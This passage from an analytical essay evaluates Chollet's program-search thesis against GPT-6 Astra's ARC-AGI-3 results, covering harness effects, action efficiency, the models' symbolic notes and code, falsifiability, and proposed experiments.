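In September ARC Prize began publishing both kinds of result. Across the games that GPT-6 Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs were 3.66 times as fast and used about half as many tokens. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the higher score and declared the benchmark saturated. Constantin (2026) disagreed in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

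That title overstates the harness's role. The Provider Adapter added 37 points to Astra's score, but it contains no information about the games and doesn't choose moves. Without it, Astra still scored 55 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol had two months earlier, and neither model could keep its hidden reasoning in those tests. Most of the improvement must have come from the model.

### Whether the early scores showed a limit of the models

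In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the possibility that the low scores were "just a fleeting artifact" that would vanish once models had better memories. This was partly right for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score nearly tripled with no change to the model, so much of its failure on the public games came from forgetting. But it still scored about ten points below the average tester, a gap that memory alone doesn't explain.

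Nobody has published the same comparison for the models tested in March and May. GPT-5.5 tended to reopen settled questions, as one would expect from a model whose reasoning is discarded after every move. Opus 4.7's false theories are harder to attribute to the harness, because a model that kept all its reasoning might have held on to them even more firmly.

The strongest evidence that the early models had unused ability comes from custom software. Using program-writing software built by Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 99% on the public games, with help from Claude Fable 5 on the games where Opus was weaker. Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% in the official test. But Chollet's rule would exclude this software because the researchers supplied the strategy. The result shows that a model could follow such a method, but not that it would have thought of one. A defender of the program-search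 thesis could fairly add that the method was close to what Chollet recommends.

A fairer comparison with people would have let the models remember their own thoughts from the start, since the human testers could. The foundation can reply that the models could write their plans in their visible replies, which did carry over, and that an able player would have noticed the problem and taken better notes, as GPT-6 Astra later did. On that view, the official test measured real ability, but at managing a limited memory as well as working out new rules. The early scores are therefore good evidence that the models of spring 2026 could not play unfamiliar games unaided under those conditions, but much weaker evidence for the thesis's claim that they could not assemble a new program.

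### Verdict on action efficiency

The sixth prediction was that people would remain more efficient than AI in the number of actions they used. After the trial games in August 2025, ARC Prize wrote that this measure revealed "a clear divide" between the two. The foundation expected that even an AI system that solved a game would need to explore far more than a person.

Astra, by contrast, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of the levels it completed in a Provider Adapter run that scored 98.6%, as Buntz (2026) also reported in the trade magazine R&D World. On average it used 51.7% fewer moves per level. ARC Prize acknowledged that it had expected action efficiency to "remain a dividing line" and that Astra had surpassed people on its measure. It now thinks leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. If so, counting moves adds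 little information beyond which levels a model completes.

The prediction was proven wrong about six months after the benchmark's launch. The result is still open to objections. The technical report's bar covers all the private games, but ARC Prize tested Astra only on the semi-private half. No model has reached 100% under the Standard harness, but the forecast did not specify a harness, and Chollet had accepted settings like Astra's in July, before its release. OpenAI could also have trained Astra on similar games, which the technical report treats as a form of overfitting. However, the designers had made the private games unlike the public ones to limit the benefit of such training, and ARC Prize did not raise this objection when it reported Astra's score.

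The human baseline may make AI look somewhat better than it should. ARC Prize paid testers $5 for each game they finished, however many moves they took, so they had little reason to use fewer moves. Nobody told the models how ARC Prize would score them, so they had no special incentive to use fewer moves either.

The benchmark also counts only moves, not thinking, so a model can consider a hundred possible moves and be scored only on the one it makes. Astra's run cost about $315 per game, roughly 25 times the $12.78 that ARC Prize paid people per attempt before bonuses. The technical report had listed time and computing power among the resources that an intelligent system should save, but its authors chose to use the number of moves as the single measure for all of them, and people no longer had the advantage on that measure.

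## The symbolic notes and code that models wrote for themselves

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 refuted the forecast that people would stay more efficient than AI, but also gave supporters of the program-search thesis new evidence. While playing, Astra wrote compact symbolic descriptions of the games, and when it could run code, it wrote programs to plan its moves. Chollet had long said that AI would need to work with programs like these. The results can also be read as evidence against the thesis, because a trained language model produced the symbols by itself, without a separate component built in for them.

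### Astra's shorthand

Under the Standard harness, Astra used its notes to track objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans, according to ARC Prize, and it wrote many of them in a shorthand closer to algebra than to English. In s5i5, a game in which the player clicks on controls to rotate, lengthen and shorten coloured mechanisms, one note begins:

```
L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…
```

"L8" is the level, "q2" records how far the hub has turned, and "14=1" means that the mechanism in colour 14 has a length of 1. At the same point in the game, Astra wrote a plan:

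```
extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1
```

This means lengthening the colour-8 mechanism to 3, pulling the colour-10 one back to 2, then shortening the colour-8 one to 1. A slightly later note lists where the controls are, including "14+=(59,11)", which presumably means that clicking at column 59, row 11 lengthens the colour-14 mechanism. If each click adds one unit, extending that mechanism from 1 to 3 takes two clicks.

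Together these notes are much like a small program, with variables, an ordered list of operations and a table of how to perform each one. They also link each control to its effect and each effect to a plan, which Claude Opus 4.7 had failed to do in the paint-bucket game. Astra reads the notes and makes the moves itself instead of having a computer run them, so they fall somewhere between plain-language instructions and executable code. They are also very compact, with the first note describing a screen of 4,096 cells in about 30 characters.

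ARC Prize chose these excerpts because they were striking, and it had seen similar behaviour in other models. It did not report any test of how much the notation helped, such as changing "q2" to "q3" in a note and checking whether Astra's next clicks went wrong. The notes must have mattered under the Standard harness, where Astra had little other memory. But Astra scored much higher with the Provider Adapter, which preserves its hidden reasoning and so makes visible notes less important.

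Astra may not have invented the shorthand entirely for these games. AINews, a newsletter from Latent Space, reports in its roundup of the OpenAI launch that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra's reasoning in general more compressed and harder to interpret. Astra may have learned to write tersely in training, then applied the habit to hubs and mechanisms it had never seen.

### The programs it wrote for a maze

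ARC Prize also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness from Duke University that lets a model write and run code in a sandbox. Astra made a different set of tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it built them up as the game got harder:

1. `maze_solver.py` handled navigation.
2. `combat_solver.py` added rules for fighting.
3. `patrol_solver.py` modelled how the patrols moved.
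4. `sync_state.py` checked Astra's predictions against what appeared on the screen.

A maze solver typically uses breadth-first search, which lists every position the player can reach in one move, then in two, and so on, skipping positions it has already found. In a maze with 200 open cells, it considers at most 200 positions. Patrols make this harder, because a cell that is safe on one turn may be deadly on the next. If the patrols repeat their route every 12 turns, the solver has to consider up to 200 × 12, or 2,400, combinations of place and time, which a computer can still search almost instantly.

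The route is only as good as the rules behind it, so a script that checks predictions is essential. In outline, such a check might be:

```
for before, move, after in history:
    if predict(before, move) != after:
        report_mismatch(before, move, after)
```

Each mismatch identifies a rule that needs correcting. This is a refinement loop of the kind that *ARC Prize 2025* counts as program optimisation.

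A solver like this searches over moves while the rules of the game stay fixed. Chollet proposed searching over programs, which here would mean generating many candidate sets of rules and keeping those that fit. ARC Prize describes Astra writing and checking rules, but not searching through many alternatives. Any search that produced the rules took place mostly inside the model.

### What running code added

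ARC Prize gave no score for Astra with PRO-LONG, and it cautioned that any such result would measure the model and its tools together, since the human testers had no code interpreter. The best evidence on how much code helps therefore comes from earlier models. In *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the harness adds an entry to a log after every move, with the level, the score, a summary of the model's plan, the move and the resulting screen. The log keeps every entry and can exceed 320,000 lines, far more than a model can read at once, so the model searches it with text-matching commands or Python.

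The researchers gave GPT-5.5 progressively more powerful tools on the 25 public games:

| What GPT-5.5 could do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Read files | 23.1% |
| Also search text | 27.2% |
| Also run Python | 38.3% |
| Also write and edit files | 41.2% |

With all these tools but no log, the model scored 24.0%. Neither a full record nor code got it much past 24% without the other, but together they added about 17 points.

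The prompt was around 30 lines long and did not ask for a model of the game, but GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote one. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze at once, it coded the rules and ran a breadth-first search over the blocks' joint positions, finding routes of more than 50 moves. With four possible moves per turn, there are about 10³⁰ sequences of that length, but if each block can occupy 200 cells, there are only 40,000 joint positions to check. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on this game in all five runs with the log, compared with an average of 34.2% without it. The log made less difference in games such as cd82, where the current screen shows most of what the player needs to know.

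Other harnesses give the model more direction. WorldModeler has a prompt of about 600 lines telling the model to write and keep updating a simulator in Python. Schema, the software by Zeng and colleagues, gives similar instructions. Arcgentica divides the work among an orchestrator and four specialised subagents. Fox and colleagues compared all three with PRO-LONG under a limit of 500 moves per game:

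| Model | PRO-LONG | More directive harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.4% | 39.0% (Arcgentica) |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.2% | 45.1% (WorldModeler) |
| Claude Fable 5, better of two runs | 82.1% | 84.4% (Schema, also using Opus 4.8) |

Explicit instructions to build a simulator raised scores by two to four points and used 4.2 to 5.8 times as many tokens. The gain is uncertain because PRO-LONG's average with GPT-5.5 has a margin of error of 3.5 points and WorldModeler played each game only once. These models were able to choose a program-based method without detailed instructions for it.

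One result also bears on Chollet's idea of a growing library of reusable programs. When the researchers deleted all of GPT-5.5's saved files after each call, its score fell only from 41.2% to 40.7%, apparently because it could reconstruct what it needed from the log. But since the model started each game afresh, the experiment couldn't test the main benefit Chollet expects from a library, carrying abstractions from one problem to another.

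GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 came out after the public ARC games, so their training data may include them. PRO-LONG also helped outside ARC, in the old dungeon game NetHack, where GPT-5.6's average best progress over five attempts rose from 13.5% to 24.5%.

### Playing with reasoning effort at "none"

If Astra depended on long deliberation before each move, turning that deliberation off should have ruined its play. ARC Prize tested it at six levels of reasoning effort on the semi-private games:

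| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Even without reasoning and under the Standard harness, Astra scored more than four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol had at maximum effort in July. More thinking during the test can't explain that improvement, so most of it must come from Astra's training or design.

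Astra's 96.7% with the Provider Adapter also rules out brute-force trial and error in the games themselves, because it means Astra explored about as efficiently as a person. Under ARC-AGI-3's squared scoring, a model that was equally efficient on every level would score 96.7% if it used 1.7% more moves than the human baseline.

Astra may still have needed search at test time, because it could revise its notes and try something else over hundreds of turns. The Provider Adapter also preserved what ARC Prize calls an "opaque reasoning state", whose contents outsiders can't see when effort is set to "none". A static puzzle with one short answer and no visible working would be a fairer test of whether the model needs to adapt at all.

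Astra may also have moved some of its thinking into its notes. Under the Standard harness, it scored twice as high with reasoning set to "none" as with it set to "low", which is hard to explain if "none" means less thought. Perhaps at "low" Astra thought in hidden text that the harness then discarded, while at "none" it had to think in visible text that it could keep. This is only a guess, and ARC Prize offers no explanation.

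Reasoning effort mattered much more under the Standard harness, where Astra had to rebuild its understanding from notes. Going from low to max effort raised its score there by 45 points. With the Provider Adapter, all six scores fell within about three points of one another, although scores so close to 100% leave little room for differences. More reasoning also tended to make runs cheaper, because a model that thinks longer can finish in fewer moves.

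Some of the search may leave no written trace. The AI Security Institute estimated the longest task, in human working time, that each model could handle without a chain of thought. AINews reports 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra* (Reece, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Astra uses recurrent depth, running information through the same layers several times. HUGINN, the small model that sometimes changed its answer internally, also works this way. If the report is right, Astra could consider and reject a rule without writing anything, even at "none". Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI pushed back on concerns about the story, but the reply Reece quotes neither confirms nor denies the design.

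### Vindication for whom?

Gary Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), published the same day as ARC Prize's analysis, he described it as "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly builds and uses such models. He called his view very tentative, said the key question was how robust the ability is, and regretted that so little was known about how Astra works.

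Marcus's claim is fair as far as the usefulness of symbols goes. But he had also suggested that they would come from something other than a language model. In August 2025, in *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, he described neurosymbolic AI as "the alternative to LLMs". If Astra is a language model that learned to write symbols, it supports his case for symbols but makes an alternative to LLMs seem less necessary.

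Chollet also credited Astra with "efficient on-the-fly symbolic world modeling" and an emergent shorthand, according to AINews's summary of his posts. AINews reports that Astra saturated the benchmark about twice as fast as he had expected. In an analysis that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize says the benchmark required AI to build causal models of unfamiliar worlds efficiently, and that Astra "clears this bar". ARC Prize adds that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world.

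Responding to critics of ARC-AGI-3 earlier in 2026, Chollet said that when people build elaborate software around a model, the software is the human intelligence and the model merely executes it, as eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* paraphrases him. That is a reasonable objection to Schema. ARC Prize's own harnesses gave Astra somewhere to keep notes, but Astra came up with the notation. If that shorthand was emergent, nobody designed it, and by Chollet's standard the model deserves the credit.

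Training may well have taught Astra to search for programs, and a defender could argue that this is the missing component, built by gradient descent. Chollet has a different design in mind. According to Summify's machine-written summary of an interview, his company Ndea is developing a learning system, separate from deep learning, that is meant to learn from less data. It would look for the shortest symbolic model that explains the data, which gradient descent can't do. The summary gives the chance of early success as around 10–15%. Astra's results show that models can write useful symbolic descriptions without such a system, but they don't show that it would fail or that it wouldn't be more efficient.

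### Verdict on the architecture claim for general models

The idea that strong systems use symbolic programs on unfamiliar problems has held up well. Running Python added 11 points to GPT-5.5's score, models wrote simulators without being told to, and Astra's notes resemble programs even where it had no interpreter. It is less clear whether programs are necessary. Astra scored 99.9%, and ARC Prize did not report any code execution. Its shorthand is executable only in the loose sense that Astra can follow it.

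The stronger claim, that success needs a built-in component for searching over programs, was wrong on the public evidence. OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and nobody has produced evidence of a separate symbolic search. No system built around such a search has achieved a comparable result. Case and Danger, whose AlexNot searches over programs without a neural network, offer only a design sketch for ARC-AGI-3.

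OpenAI's secrecy leaves some doubt about Astra, because an undisclosed search component would change this verdict. There is less doubt that a language model can write programs for an unfamiliar game without a special component. Tufa's June competition entry used an open Alibaba model, whose design anyone can inspect, to write and run Python as it played.

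## Whether the thesis can still be proved wrong

Supporters and critics of the program-search thesis both cited GPT-6 Astra's results as evidence for their side, so it is fair to ask whether any result could still count against the thesis. The answer differs for each of its three claims.

### What each claim rules out

According to the scaling claim, a pretrained model that answers in a single pass cannot score high on unfamiliar tasks. This prediction is specific, and a company with such a model could test it cheaply. But the claim is less likely to be proved wrong now than in 2024, because developers train nearly all their leading models to reason, and outsiders can rarely test a model as it was at the end of pretraining.

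It may also have been less daring than it sounded. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* (Bouchard, 2025) cites a March 2025 survey of 475 experts by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But producing AGI is much harder than solving a set of puzzles, and many people who doubted that scaling would reach AGI might still have expected it to beat ARC.

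The architecture claim rules out success without an explicit search over executable programs. On the public evidence, the ARChitects' system succeeded without one in 2024, and o3 and Astra did so later. Defenders can adopt a weaker version of the claim. In the December 2024 post that Bouchard quotes, Chollet recalled describing guided program search as the "best path to get to AGI". If it is only the best path, a rival approach's success would not refute the claim, and critics would have to show that the rival also needs less data or computing power.

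Chollet's prediction about AGI's architecture would need to limit the learned weights as well as the lines of code to distinguish his design from a language model. According to Summify's machine-written summary of a March 2026 interview, he believes that true AGI might be a codebase of under 10,000 lines. But a minimal program for training a GPT-style model takes only a few hundred lines, since the model's billions of weights are data, not code.

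The broad claim, that any system which solves new tasks is doing program search, rules out almost nothing. Let f be a trained network, E the solved examples in a puzzle and x the test input. The network's answer is f(E, x). Hold the examples fixed, and what remains depends on x alone:

p(x) = f(E, x)

This p turns an input into an output, so it is a program, and nobody wrote it beforehand because the puzzle is new. The network has therefore "assembled a new program" just by reading the examples. It has also assembled one if its answer is wrong, or if it ignores the examples and copies the input. Even a pretrained model that refuted the scaling claim by solving every puzzle in one pass would count as a success for the broad claim.

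Chollet's usage comes close to this. In the same December 2024 post, he says that adapting to novelty requires program synthesis, then adds that "you could also do test-time training, or search in latent space" to recombine knowledge at test time. A year later, ARC Prize wrote that "refinement is intelligence". On the page for its October 2026 research summit, the foundation describes frontier systems as "increasingly neither purely deep learning nor purely symbolic", a description that would be hard to disprove for any system that can write code.

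Chollet gives the broad claim some content by contrasting assembling a program with what he calls "memorize, fetch, apply". But he has mostly used the score to tell the two apart. He inferred that GPT-4o was fetching because it failed, and that o3 was assembling a program because it succeeded. The contrast is testable only if someone can identify fetching without knowing whether the system got the answer right.

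### Popper, Lakatos and the dated statements

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. We learn nothing about the world from a theory that fits every possible observation.

Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's, thought scientists could reasonably keep a theory after a failed prediction by adjusting the assumptions around it. He called a research programme progressive if such adjustments led to new predictions that came true, and degenerating if they only absorbed results that people already knew.

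Lakatos's standard requires knowing what people said before each result, and ARC's history is unusually good for this because the statements have dates.

| Date | Statement by Chollet or ARC Prize | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | A larger model will still fail at ARC | Right for models that answer directly |
| June 2024 | Competition winners will combine deep learning with program search | Wrong in 2024 and 2025, unsettled for 2026 |
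| September 2024 | Systems like o1 will struggle to produce brand new reasoning | Wrong by December, if o3 was a scaled-up o1 |
| December 2024 | o3 succeeded by searching over programs | An explanation after the result |
| December 2024 | Such systems depend on human-written reasoning | Wrong by January 2025 |
| Before March 2026 | Action efficiency will keep dividing people from AI | Wrong by September 2026 |

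The scaling claim does well by this standard. Chollet made the forecast when Patel and others seriously expected the next models to beat ARC, and it was correct. The architecture claim also led to new predictions, but they mostly failed. The table includes the broad claim only as an explanation of something that had already happened. The one new prediction attached to that explanation, about human-written reasoning, failed within weeks.

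Mike Knoop argues that the ARC benchmarks themselves have predictive power, because they identify gaps in what AI can do before the missing abilities become useful in products (reported in TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3*, 2026). His evidence was that the first version was beaten when reasoning models arrived, and the second when coding agents became capable in late 2025. He made both connections in hindsight, and a benchmark that is beaten at the same time as a new ability appears has not predicted that ability.

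Knoop did commit himself in advance on the third version, saying that progress on it would likely signal when agents could work effectively in open-ended domains they had not seen before. When Astra saturated the games six months later, however, ARC Prize said they had a "tightly bounded scope and format" that doesn't represent the open-endedness of the real world. If that is right, the score was never a good signal of what Knoop had in mind. Marcus expects "loads of problems" on open-ended real-world tasks, with the best performance where answers can be verified. Testing Astra on such tasks would show whose prediction was closer.

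### The charge of moving goalposts

Much of the criticism of ARC Prize comes from people posting under pseudonyms. In September 2026 intenex, a commenter on Hacker News, argued that a model that can saturate the best-known test of progress towards AGI, after the test has been made harder several times, must effectively be AGI. In March, a poster in the FutureTimeline forum's thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* had predicted that once models beat the new games, Chollet would say the companies had gamed the test and then release ARC-AGI-4. eWeek reported that a critic known as @scaling01 accused ARC Prize of designing the scoring to produce low numbers.

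The foundation has a good answer on AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target". Chollet and Knoop had already promised further versions of the benchmark in January 2025. As another forum member pointed out in reply to the March prediction, Chollet had never acted as though it would be otherwise.

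This makes ARC a one-way test. Failing it shows that a system isn't AGI, but passing it doesn't show that the system is. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that, after Astra's results, Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". By Chollet's criterion, the evidence would be a long run of failed attempts to write a new test that is easy for people and hard for AI.

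Critics have a better case on what language models can do. In June 2024 the proposed limit was any truly novel puzzle. After o3 it became puzzles with several interacting rules, then efficient play in unfamiliar games, and now it is invention. Chollet and ARC Prize changed the limit publicly each time and explained why, which is what people should do when they are wrong. ARC Prize also admitted that its hypothesis about action efficiency had failed. Still, models passed each of the earlier limits in less time than the one before, and that should affect how much anyone trusts the next one.

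The forum prediction was half right. ARC-AGI-4 is on its way, but ARC Prize did not say that OpenAI had exploited the games. It had suspected something similar only with the first two benchmarks.

That suspicion can make the thesis impossible to prove wrong. A reader commenting at The Algorithmic Bridge wrote that a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 would "still be irrelevant", because companies always saturate these benchmarks by building large collections of similar games. The reader may be right about how companies train, but someone who discounts every possible score in advance can no longer use the benchmark to test the thesis. ARC Prize avoided this by crediting Astra with real progress towards generalisation.

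### Chollet's forecasts about timing

Chollet predicted that his own test would soon be beaten, which someone protecting a theory from evidence would be unlikely to do. In a February 2026 post, quoted by a commenter replying to intenex, he expected ARC-AGI-3 to last "about one year". He wrote that models did very poorly with minimal software around them, but that if the big companies targeted the games directly, "numbers will go up fast".

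After Astra, in another post quoted in the same thread, Chollet compared the result with what he had said at the launch. He wrote that saturation had come "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that the speed of progress "will surprise a lot of people". One commenter pointed out that six months instead of twelve isn't much of a miss. The forecast was reasonably good, and Chollet reported the error himself.

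But the forecast is hard to reconcile with the foundation's belief that action efficiency would keep separating people from AI. The benchmark's score measures action efficiency, and a model equally efficient on every level would need to stay within about 8% of the human baseline to score 85%. Predicting saturation within a year therefore came close to predicting that AI would match people's efficiency by then. Chollet may have expected the gap to last only until companies trained on similar games, but then ARC Prize should have included that condition in its hypothesis.

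According to Summify's summary of the March 2026 interview, he also expects AGI in 2030, around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7. His remark after Astra was about the benchmark and didn't give a new date for AGI, although finding progress twice as fast as he expected gives him a reason to bring the date forward. Neither forecast is much of a test of the thesis, because people who believe in program search and people who believe in scaling could both expect AGI by 2030 and still disagree about what kind of system it would be.

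### How long each version lasted

Chollet's fifth prediction was that people would still be able to make tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. In 2024 he gave no end date, but we can at least measure how long each set of tasks stayed hard. The table counts a benchmark as solved at a score of 85%, the target for the competition's grand prize.

| Benchmark | Launch | First frontier score of at least 85% | Time taken | Average human score |
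|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | December 2024 | 61 months | 64% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Spring 2026 | About 13 months | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | March 2026 | September 2026 | 5 months | 48% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | March 2026 | Not by early December 2026 | Over 8 months | 48% |

The human averages come from separate studies with different rules, and the last is OpenAI's estimate, so differences of a few points mean little.

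Each version lasted less than half as long as the one before, unless only results from the Standard harness count. Three benchmarks are too few to establish a trend, though, and the first faced less pressure than the others. Few companies gave it much attention before the 2024 competition, while ARC Prize tested the latest models on the second and third as those models came out.

The time to 85% also doesn't show how suddenly the scores rose. Chollet noted in the announcement quoted by Willison (2024) that models took four years to reach 5% on the first version of the benchmark. They then took about seven months to reach 87.5%. A low score in one month is therefore poor evidence about scores over the next year.

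Cost limits would lengthen some of these times. TBPN Digest reports that ARC Prize caps spending at $10,000 per verification run so that companies can't win by brute force. Astra's best run cost nearly twice that, and o3's high-compute run cost far more. The cap makes sense for a leaderboard, but prediction 5 was about what is hard for AI, and Chollet didn't attach a budget to it.

The gap at launch between the average tester and the best model available at the time has also shrunk, from roughly 64 points to 56 and then 48. The models still started near zero each time, and the gap shrank because the new tasks were harder for people.

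The prediction was right twice, with ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. AI had solved neither test when it appeared, and ordinary people could solve every task, though the average tester scored well below 100%. As of December 2026, the prediction is unsettled. Leading models score close to 100% on the newest version with the Provider Adapter, and even under the Standard harness the best score, 81.2%, is far above the estimated human average. ARC-AGI-4 is not due until the first quarter of 2027, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. People may well be able to write another such test, but ARC Prize hasn't yet shown one.

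The foundation could make this prediction much easier to judge by publishing the tasks it rejects. To build a new version of the benchmark, designers write candidate tasks, check that people can do them and presumably discard those that models solve easily. The final benchmark would therefore look equally hard for AI whether models had solved 30% or 99% of the candidates that people found easy. At 30%, designers would have plenty of tasks left to choose from. At 99%, they would need to write about 100 tasks that people find easy to keep one, and would be close to the point where Chollet says creating tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI becomes "simply impossible".

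### Applying ideas and inventing them

The current version of the limit is that models can apply ideas but not invent them. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* said that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were well out of reach and that reasoning models were "bottlenecked by human intelligence". By December, ARC Prize was calling this the invention gap. Faisal says ARC-AGI-4 will test for it with tasks that require genuinely new ideas.

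The earlier benchmarks were hard for AI and fairly easy for people, but inventing something new is hard for nearly everyone. If most people also fail ARC-AGI-4, low scores from AI won't support prediction 5. The designers would need tasks that require small inventions ordinary people make routinely, such as finding a use for an unfamiliar tool or making up a notation to keep track of something, which Astra has already done.

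The mathematical results of 2026 are the obvious evidence against an invention gap. ARC Prize points to two of them: OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with an outside force, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. In Faisal's paraphrase, ARC Prize thinks they show that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has formalised them. On this reading, people still supply the problem and its formal statement.

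That understates how hard the proofs were to find. These problems were easy to state precisely, but generations of mathematicians could not solve them, and many expected that a solution would need new ideas. "Exhaustively" is also misleading if it suggests trying everything, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. However much computing power it had, a search would not get far without a very good way of choosing where to look.

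It is harder to say whether the ideas came from the machines. Alpöge worked with Claude, so credit for any new idea in the Riemann proof is shared. Mathematics can also be checked exactly, so these results are consistent with the foundation's older claim that models do best where they have enough knowledge and their answers can be verified.

Another result makes these abilities hard to rank. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines, when it scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Much of that low score came from the harness. Even so, it would be a mistake to rank the benchmarks with invention at the top and infer that a model that struggles at one level can't have reached a higher one.

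The invention claim is also hard to test, because "applying known ideas" can describe almost any discovery afterwards. In the discussion that intenex started, one commenter argued that Einstein's great strength was connecting research from separate fields, which language models might be good at. Another proposed a stricter standard, asking for the equivalent of a new definition rather than another theorem or counterexample. That is closer to what people usually mean by invention. One can check it by seeing whether other researchers use the new concept for problems it wasn't made for, but this takes years.

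Rediscovery is quicker to test. Case and Danger report that a version of AlexNot recovers known differential equations from sparse, noisy data in physics, the life sciences and business. AlexNot isn't trained on text, so it can't be recalling the equations, although its designers chose its building blocks knowing what sort of answer to expect. A language model, however, has probably seen the answer in its training data. To avoid this, commenters in the Hacker News discussion suggested training one only on text from before 1899 and testing whether it arrives at relativity. Success would be hard to explain away, but failure would be weaker evidence, because so little text survives from before that date that the model would be weak in other ways too.

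### Experiments that could count against each claim

To test the scaling claim, a developer would take several models of different sizes at the end of pretraining, before any training to reason. Each model would have to answer newly written hidden tasks immediately, without writing out any working. The tasks should differ from the public ones in style as well as content, as *ARC-AGI-3* now recommends for all private test sets. The developer should also confirm that the pretraining data contained no bulk collections of generated puzzles. Presenting the grids as lists of objects as well as digits would reduce the effect of poor perception.

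A score above 80%, the figure Patel put to Chollet, would refute the claim. Scores that rose steadily with model size towards the human average of about 60% would also be strong evidence against it. On a test of 120 tasks, which is an ordinary size, the standard error for a true score of 80% is under four points, so one test would be enough to detect a score that high.

The architecture claim needs matched models with and without code execution. The large gain that Zeng and colleagues got on the public games doesn't isolate the effect of running programs, because their software also gave the model a method and a better memory. A cleaner experiment would give one open model the same memory and token budget under three conditions:

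1. It reasons in plain language only.
2. It may write programs but can't run them.
3. It may write programs and run them.

Comparing the second condition with the third would show what running the code adds beyond writing it. If the model solved unfamiliar tasks reliably in the first condition, running code would not be necessary, however much it helped in the third. If plain language also matched running code on tasks with long chains of exact steps, using the same amount of compute, even the weaker claim that program search is the best path would be in doubt. A gap that widened as the tasks got longer, and stayed wide in more capable models, would support Chollet.

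Defenders of the broad claim would have to say what a search must contain before anyone could test it. A reasonable minimum is that the system generates more than one candidate rule, compares the candidates with the examples and chooses between them based on the result. Researchers could look for these steps inside an open model while it works on the mirror-image puzzle from the start of this reference. The puzzle's first example fits two rules, sliding the cells to the right and flipping the grid, and its second example rules out sliding.

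The researchers would first train probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to detect each rule. A model that searches should represent both rules after the first example, and the sliding rule should fade after the second. They would then artificially restore the sliding rule. If the model was choosing between candidate rules, the middle row of its answer should change from 2 0 0 to 0 0 2.

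A model that solved many new puzzles while representing only one rule at a time, and without ever dropping a rule because an example contradicted it, would count against this stricter form of the broad claim. Researchers might also fail to find candidate rules because their probes are bad, so they should first test the probes on a small network trained to search.

The most useful step for testing the invention claim would be for ARC Prize to publish, before ARC-AGI-4 launches, what counts as a new idea, how ordinary people score, and what result from an AI system would show that the gap had closed. Researchers could also ask models to match several recent, unpublished discoveries, and give human teams the same problems, time and budget. Models that did as well as those teams on most of the discoveries would refute the claim, even if someone could later trace every idea the models used to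 something already in print.
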